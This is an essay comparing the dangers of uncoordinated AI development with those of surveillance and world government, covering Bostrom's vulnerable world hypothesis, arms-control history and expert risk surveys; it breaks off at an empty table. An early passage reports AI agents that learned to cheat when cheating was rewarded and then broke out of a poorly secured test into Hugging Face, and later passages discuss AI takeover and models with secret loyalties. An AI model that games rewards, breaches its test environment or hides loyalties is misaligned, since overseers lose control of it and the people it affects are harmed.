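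His other reason for alarm is speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical progress in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if AI research advanced the same way. He conceded that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it.

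Christiano's shorter-term estimates depend on different conditions. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if development does not slow, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, whether or not it does so. In Zvi Mowshowitz's notes on the same interview, Christiano puts the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them.

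All these figures depend partly on how much developers compete. If developers could slow down together, they would have more time to find out whether their safety methods worked. Christiano also pointed out that people and countries would take a risk by not using AI while others used it. So someone who agrees with him that the technology is dangerous may still have a reason to keep building it.

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal doubt that estimates like these are useful. They have spent much of their careers criticising environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they say they are not experts on AI. They think one should examine how a catastrophe would happen before putting a number on it. They see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave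 them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured place to work, and deliberately turned off safeguards that its commercial products have. The two writers compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

Christiano would probably accept much of this. He too thinks the agents learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded, and his argument does not require them to be conscious. The disagreement is about whether safeguards that work on today's products would still work on far more capable systems, which one incident cannot settle. But the fact that the safeguards were off does not make the incident much less worrying, because companies run their most capable models internally before they sell them, and the companies most likely to leave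 a test poorly secured are those in a hurry.

### One misjudgment is enough

Developers who wish everyone well can cause a disaster if each decides alone, even if they are not racing one another. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member acts only if they believe the action would do more good than harm. A harmful action will still happen if even one member misjudges it, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

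Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that an AI model is safe to release as open weights. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 40 per cent. With twenty laboratories, it is about 64 per cent. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the laboratories all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release could be close to 5 per cent.

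In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and this did nothing to prevent the damage.

In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism. They knew this might help other countries build one, but they believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a small security elite and that ending that secrecy was worth the risk. In trying to reduce the concentration of power, they may have made the weapon easier to acquire.

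Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could hold a vote and accept the result, or demand stronger evidence when more people are able to act. In one of their calculations, each person in a group of four should act only if they estimate that the benefits exceed the harms by at least the size of a typical error in such estimates. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended certain genetic experiments until they could agree on safety rules.

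Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their principle. They answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the brave successes better than the failures, and that scientists in past centuries were so deferential that they needed more defiance.

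Defiance is probably less desirable when others can't undo the result. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, whereas critics can still rebut a mistaken book after it is published. A general habit of conformity, though, would protect anyone plotting to seize power, because it would discourage employees from exposing them.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten governments must all approve a safety measure and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good measure will fail about 40 per cent of the time. These vetoes protect governments from an oppressive inspectorate, but they also make a useful one harder to create.

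### When destructive people get the means

Votes and better evidence can restrain people who want to avoid harm, but not people who want to cause it. Suppose one person in ten million would commit mass murder if they had the means. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that one of them would do it is about one in ten thousand. If a hundred million people have the means, about ten would.

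The numbers are invented, but such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill on a large scale. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain they used was harmless. Their nerve gas attack on the city's underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than they could have killed with better technique. An AI system that could have corrected their mistakes would have made them much more dangerous. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis includes technologies that make mass destruction easy for small groups.

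Writers in the Breakthrough Journal consider human misuse a far more obvious danger than AI systems acting for themselves. They also object to treating extinction as the standard for harm. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through an AI-assisted nuclear war because the world does not have enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

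Wider access also helps people who repair software, so it does not always make society less safe. Diseases are harder to defend against, because a vaccine takes longer to test and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

Developers can also lose control of a technology without releasing it. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), claims that the Chinese government may already be stealing the parameters of American models. He is campaigning for new laws, and outsiders would find such theft hard to confirm. Christiano worries that a company could develop a dangerous system, pause, and then have it stolen. The company would then be in a close race with a thief who might be less careful. In the race model, if theft cut a lead from 0.2 to 0.05 while enmity was 0.5, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Christiano therefore wants companies to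 stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

### Losing influence without a tyrant

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of society even if AI systems did what their owners asked and nobody tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without people. Ball made a similar point about governments that no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, as did Drago and Laine. Kulveit and colleagues go further, suggesting that even AI owners and government officials may end up with little control.

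In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work better, a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than a competitor that does not, so it will either give up the checks or lose business. As wages shrink, firms will have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to supply other automated firms. The economy might grow quickly throughout, which would make the change easy to miss. People could become richer for a time while their share of economic power fell. Later, automated firms might outbid them for land and energy.

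Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to believe them and pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write and spread ideas, and could eventually do so mostly among themselves, which would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate it with little prompting. The persona did little damage, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

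Governments would have their own reasons to replace officials with AI, such as lower costs, less corruption and the fear of falling behind other states. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted laws too complicated for voters or legislators to follow. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a society to the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists are flourishing, with better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

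Competition drives all these changes, much as Dafoe thinks it spread farming, because those who refuse to use AI lose ground to those who use it. Uncoordinated development therefore threatens freedom as well as safety, but not quite in Berlin's or Pettit's sense. Berlin was concerned with interference by other people and Pettit with control by another agent, and a market that no longer needs people is not an example of either. People would instead lose freedom in its third sense, the collective ability to change how they are governed. They might later also be dominated in Pettit's sense, if a government with automated police no longer needed their consent.

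Nobody has yet observed this process from start to finish, and parts of the argument are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. But a society with collapsing wages and angry voters might stop building data centres. Competition has also not always overridden people's interests. Rich countries limited working hours and banned child labour, although both measures raised costs. But employers and governments still needed workers then, and AI might remove that need. To find out whether people are losing influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important corporate decisions AI systems make and how well elections still influence policy.

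Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this loss of human influence. A country could tax AI heavily or require that people rather than AI make important decisions, but if other countries did not follow, the strongest economies would be those where people had the least influence. Such limits would therefore need international coordination, and even then the researchers expect them mainly to buy time.

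## Would preventing technological disaster require a tyranny?

Whoever enforces a strict international limit on a dangerous technology needs to monitor and forbid a great deal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that people might one day invent something so dangerous that civilisation could survive only by watching everybody and giving some authority power over every state. His critics think such a system could easily be worse than the disasters it prevented.

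### Drawing inventions from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

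Nick Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

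The default condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

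Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes too easy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to set one off with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. To persuade other physicists not to publish the idea, Szilard would have had to explain why, which would have spread it further. Governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden them, and extortionists, fanatics and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

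In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have a strong reason to do something devastating. If navies could easily track missile submarines, for instance, the country that launched its nuclear weapons first might destroy its rival's weapons and survive. Each country would fear that the other was about to strike, which could start a war that neither wanted. In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

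Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresees, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

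Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them might be able to set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has checked this only roughly, but his point does not depend on the example being exact.

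### Why Bostrom settles on policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technological development, change human motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Stopping all technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour holding back particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cheaper uranium enrichment, for example, would barely lower the price of electricity but would greatly help people who want to build bombs. But if destruction remains easier than defence, this approach only delays disaster.

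Changing people's motives would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Suppose a thousand people would use a new technology for mass murder. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so suppose the number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the thousand to 500 would save civilisation only if the number needed was between 500 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 30 per cent of the top range, so halving would remove about 10 per cent of the risk. With a million potential attackers there would be six ranges, and halving their number would remove only about 5 per cent. Bostrom reaches the same figures by similar reasoning.

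Other measures fail in some cases too. Other scientists will eventually rediscover a secret, and governments cannot restrict materials that are already in every home. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die.

The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Policing could stop individuals from building nuclear weapons that had become easy to make, and a global authority could stop states from attacking first or refusing to cut their emissions. Some dangers would require both. If one person could make a virus that killed billions, a single state that declined to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities. They would do less against an accident like the physics experiment. He defines such accidents, which he calls Type 0, as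 mistakes that well-coordinated decision-makers would also have made, so a world government might run the experiment itself.

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. He estimates that the system could cover the whole world for about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of global output.

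Even a very accurate system for identifying would-be mass murderers would accuse many innocent people. If one person in ten million wanted to commit mass murder, there would be about 800 such people in the world. A system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in ten thousand each year would accuse about 800,000, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter.

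Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a danger appeared before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, but the system would take years to build. Governments could build it early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on to impose totalitarian rule. He suggests designing the system so that it cannot operate unless several independent bodies agree, though any one of them could then block a justified search. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, if it replaced a worse one that governments would otherwise build in a panic.

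Philosophers would call this a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, but he does not give a probability. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of these measures, on the grounds that people already know them well, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Critics who treat him as a campaigner for the panopticon therefore go too far. But he notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else in an emergency, which is close to what Russell wanted from the United States in 1945.

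### What could end a bad world government?

Eleven years earlier, Bostrom had helped to publish a warning against this remedy, Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan, an economist, writes that the brutal governments of the twentieth century, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers.

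None of the three governments stayed totalitarian for much longer than a lifetime. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours picks out two causes from Caplan's account: military defeat by foreigners and failed succession. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao died in office, and the men who eventually succeeded them had less faith in the original doctrine and relaxed control.

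These causes are connected, as Caplan explained in a 2005 post on Econlib. A totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if his successors still believe in it. But to keep up with freer countries, its future leaders have to learn about the outside world, which tends to weaken their belief. A world government would face no foreign armies, and its officials would have no richer neighbours to envy, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant with little risk. Caplan therefore thought that the great political danger was movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. An AI system that preserved a dictator's aims after his death would solve that problem.

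Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, in a passage he quoted again on Econlib (2008). He acknowledged that this involved guesswork. The figure also covers futures in which no world government forms, so he must have thought that a world government, if one did form, would be much more likely than 5 per cent to become totalitarian and last that long. If the chance of a world government were 20 per cent, for example, his estimate would imply a 25 per cent chance of that outcome.

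But free neighbours do not always bring down a totalitarian state. The Kim family has passed down power twice in North Korea, which borders a far richer and freer country. A regime without foreign enemies could also still collapse. Many large empires have broken up because their own generals and provinces turned on one another, and a world government would have more generals and provinces than any of them. It therefore seems unlikely to last a thousand years, unless machines replaced the soldiers who might rebel.

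A world government could also be democratic, but the law professor Ilya Somin expects it to be a poor democracy. He argues in the Cato Institute's *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that voters, who already know little about what their national governments do, would know even less about a global one. Like Bostrom, he points out that nobody could escape it by emigrating.

The investor Peter Thiel went further in four lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. He drew on Christian prophecies of an Antichrist, who he thought would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it. Thiel accepts that technology could cause a catastrophe, but he considers a world state created out of fear the greater evil. We can test his claim about fear against history, though not the prophecy itself. Frightened people often give their governments new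 powers. The US Congress, for instance, passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But decades of justified fear of nuclear war led states to give up very little sovereignty. Fear seems more likely to strengthen national governments than to create a world government.

### Are small groups becoming more destructive?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned a belief that made the paper seem urgent. Many people in the technology industry were warning that guns, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had not seen data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later added a comment by Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially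 up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them.

This is useful evidence against a steady trend, but a black ball could appear without one. Nobody could have foreseen Hiroshima from records of explosives up to 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

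Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because rules written for extreme cases often work badly in ordinary ones. More governance might prevent some extreme disasters and cause others, and it is hard to weigh these against each other. He thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions the response to nanotechnology. The book that contains Caplan's chapter partly supports him. In another chapter, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder warned in 2008 that molecular manufacturing, in which microscopic machines would build products and copies of themselves, might pose several global risks of "high probability". Eighteen years later, nobody has built such machines. An authority that took the warning seriously at the time would have had to police a technology that did not exist, and might have suppressed a lot of harmless chemistry.

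The writer Maxwell Tabarrok rejects a global surveillance state even if some technologies would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, mainly because states have killed far more people than terrorists have, often their own citizens and often through famine as well as massacre. He argues that a surveillance state would have to develop some of the most dangerous technologies itself, since it would need powerful weapons and AI to control everyone. It would also be tempted to suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents. He adds that governments often make problems worse even when they have the power to solve them. Most governments subsidise farming at great expense, for example, because organised farmers care more about the subsidies than other voters do. A world government might therefore be able to prevent a disaster but have little reason to do so.

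The historical record supports Tabarrok's distrust of states, since no terrorist group has killed on the scale of the governments Caplan describes. But terrorists have lacked the means to kill that many people, and Bostrom worries about a technology that would give them those means. Many of the worst mass killings also happened during wars between states, which a world government might have prevented. The record is a good reason not to trust any state with unchecked power, but a weaker reason to leave states uncoordinated.

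Tabarrok would rather speed up technology in general, hoping that protective inventions such as cheap vaccines and better masks will arrive in time. This could work where defence is cheap and quick. But a virus can spread faster than a vaccine, so inventing both on the same day would not be enough to keep people safe.

Surveillance might even create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković suggests that oppression drives a significant share of the apocalyptic residual to want destruction. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. But the novel isn't evidence for the effect, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its scientists in democratic Japan. The effect might also matter less than it seems, because by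 Bostrom's reasoning about motives, even doubling the number of potential attackers would increase the risk only slightly.

Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. This would be much less oppressive than watching everyone. But the researchers would face the same problem as Szilard, because a map of the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build them.

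### What arms control has required

Since 1945, states have tried several times to control weapons of mass destruction without a world government. In 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspection alone would not stop countries from making atomic bombs. If countries ran their own uranium enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess what each country intended to do with the enriched uranium. The committee proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, so that any country running such a plant would obviously be in violation. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations and added punishments that no country could veto.

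The Baruch Plan would have intruded deeply into the nuclear industry, but ordinary people would hardly have noticed it. The plan failed because the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first and did not want foreign inspectors in Soviet factories. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan's failure supports Bostrom's view that states often fail to cooperate when their security is at stake, even if the controls would leave their citizens alone. But it does not show that controlling the bomb required a tyranny, because the dispute was over which side would have to trust the other first.

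The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires less than a tyranny. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check their stocks of nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and many countries have since agreed to let inspectors look beyond declared sites. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Bostrom counts only nine, and partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

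American protection also helped by giving West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, as did Israeli air strikes that destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also didn't stop the superpowers from expanding their arsenals, which peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has not removed the danger of nuclear war.

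The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches further into civilian life, because ordinary factories use some of the chemicals used in weapons. Its members must declare their stockpiles and the relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though none has ever done so. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But some had not declared everything. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, but according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury the following March.

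The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its first members and secretly broke it, running a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in nominally civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Diplomats later spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets.

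The treaties with inspectors worked better than the one without, which suggests that some intrusion is worthwhile. But the weapons also differ in ways that could explain the results. Chemical weapons are not very useful against a well-equipped army, so most countries lost little by giving them up, and a biological laboratory is easier to hide than an enrichment plant. None of these treaties required anyone to watch private citizens. But civilisation could survive every violation of them, which might not be true of a black ball, and their inspectors dealt mainly with governments. The chapter on biotechnology in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book warns that such treaties are not an adequate model for dangers from individuals and small groups.

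### When a few sites are enough

Inspectors can control nuclear weapons by watching a limited number of sites because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Nielsen calculates that electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought that making a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple for someone who already had plutonium. Much of the knowledge has spread since 1945, but producing plutonium or enriched uranium still takes a reactor or a specialised plant, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding.

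Biology has no equivalent of plutonium, but governments might be able to create a weaker version of the same control. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that people could not buy their own synthesis machines. Governments could then check the companies' orders and the staff of certain laboratories without watching the whole population. This would give the companies some power over researchers, but far less than a state would gain by filming everyone. Governments would have to set this up before the machines became common, because collecting them afterwards would be much harder.

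Preventing disaster requires controlling every person only if four conditions hold at once. The ingredients must be available almost everywhere, one person or a small group must be able to use them, defences must be too slow or absent, and society must be unable to survive even a few successful attacks. Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons meet all four. No existing technology clearly does, though a virus that amateurs could make might come close. If any condition fails, governments have other options, such as guarding a scarce ingredient, distributing a vaccine or accepting a small risk.

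Even then, universal surveillance would not have to be a tyranny if courts and voters could restrain the people who ran it. Nielsen asks whether designers could create surveillance that prevents catastrophes while protecting people's liberties as well as they are protected today. He is encouraged that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, since this leaves much room for improvement. But he does not yet have a design and doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's version would outweigh its drawbacks. Courts would also find it hard to restrain a system they could not safely switch off, which was the problem with the inspectorate.

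How far controls on AI must reach may depend on how long they have to last. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, though it can be difficult to check what its owners use it for. But the computation needed to match any given model keeps falling. At the recent rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years, even if chips became no cheaper, so more and more people could afford to break a ban. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposed an indefinite pause on AI in 2023, argued that such a pause would need strong worldwide enforcement.

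A pause would slow this fall in cost, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments that the pause would forbid. But manufacturers would keep improving chips for games and phones unless the enforcers stopped them too. So governments could probably enforce a pause of a few years by controlling large data centres and chip factories, but a permanent pause might eventually require control over ordinary computers.

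## Which danger is greater?

Letting an authority control everyone's computers would be a great sacrifice for safety, but it could be justified if the alternative were bad enough. That depends on how likely each danger is, how much harm it would do, whether people could recover from it, and how far known precautions would reduce it. Experts have made rough estimates of how likely the dangers are, with and without precautions, but people who accept the same estimates can still disagree about whether a deadly disaster is worse than a permanent tyranny.

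### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

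Two of the 24 risks roughly match the two dangers. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that developers or states race one another and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" is the risk that AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups.

| | Competitive dynamics | Power centralization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | 16.6% | 18.0% |
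| 95% interval for that chance | 12.0–21.6% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic precautions | about 7% | about 11% |

The intervals show how much the averages might have changed with a different sample of experts, but not how wrong the experts might be. They overlap almost completely, so the study gives no reason to think that, without new precautions, one danger is more likely than the other.

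The experts expected precautions to help more against races than against power centralization. The starting figures can't explain this difference. A risk with a higher figure has more room to fall, as Saeri and colleagues point out, but power centralization started slightly higher and fell by less. One participant thought it might be the hardest risk to reduce, since the organisations developing AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it. 80,000 Hours is a little more hopeful, arguing that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, who could lose out to a rival. But it knows of only a few dozen people working on the AI version of the problem, so there is little evidence about what would work. It also warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

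The lower figures may not be achievable together. Each expert judged the risks separately, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the precautions. An expert thinking about races might have imagined strict government licences, and one thinking about centralised power might have imagined breaking up the largest companies. But strict licences could leave only a few large companies in the market, and breaking up those companies could create more rivals to race each other. A government would need to know how one set of policies would affect both risks, which the experts did not estimate.

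The word "catastrophe" also covers different outcomes here. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. One threshold was "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an event of that size and the permanent end of political freedom could both count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might belong with disasters that kill more than 100 million people. Two risks with the same chance of catastrophe could therefore differ greatly in severity.

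The full name of the second category is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert who expected AI to make rich people much richer, without making anyone a dictator, could still have given it a high score. A race would probably cause harm through another risk on the list. The experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks. We can't add these to the figure for competitive dynamics, because one disaster could fall into all three categories. Disinformation and loss of privacy, which would help an aspiring tyrant, also had their own categories.

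When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralization, second only to the 26.8 per cent who chose weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics were not among the top five. This may mean experts see a race mainly as a cause of other harms.

Some of the experts had volunteered for the study, and each estimated probabilities only in their own field, where they may be unusually worried. Specialists have also tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. If these biases inflated both figures about equally, the comparison is more reliable than the figures. But the five-year limit may understate the danger of concentrated power relative to that of a race, since a tyranny may need longer to become permanent, while a race could cause a disaster within hours. The experts also answered months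 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Forethought's 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published under the name nonplus in the newsletter of the institute Forethought on 26 November, gives a longer-term estimate. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, it puts the probability that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent.

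Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Davidson and colleagues worry more about company heads, since the government might see no warning signs if an AI had a secret loyalty. The disagreement is partly about how well governments will test the systems they buy.

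The 23 per cent figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. It also differs somewhat from the probability of tyranny, since it would include a committee of twenty that ruled well but exclude a cruel junta of thirty. Pettit would say that the committee dominated everyone else, but Berlin might consider the people under it largely free.

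Estimates of the chance of AI takeover are often in the same range or higher. Christiano's was close to 50 per cent if developers went as fast as they could. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These numbers don't show which danger is greater, because Forethought's estimate covers only futures in which alignment succeeds, while a takeover is likely mainly in futures in which it fails.

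To compare them, one has to decide how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose that the chance of superintelligence this century is 80 per cent, and that a superintelligence takes over half the time if alignment fails. If researchers have a 70 per cent chance of solving alignment, the overall chance of rule by fewer than 25 people is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 13 per cent. The chance of an AI takeover is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12 per cent. Other assumptions about alignment give different answers:

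| Chance that researchers solve alignment | Rule by fewer than 25 people | AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
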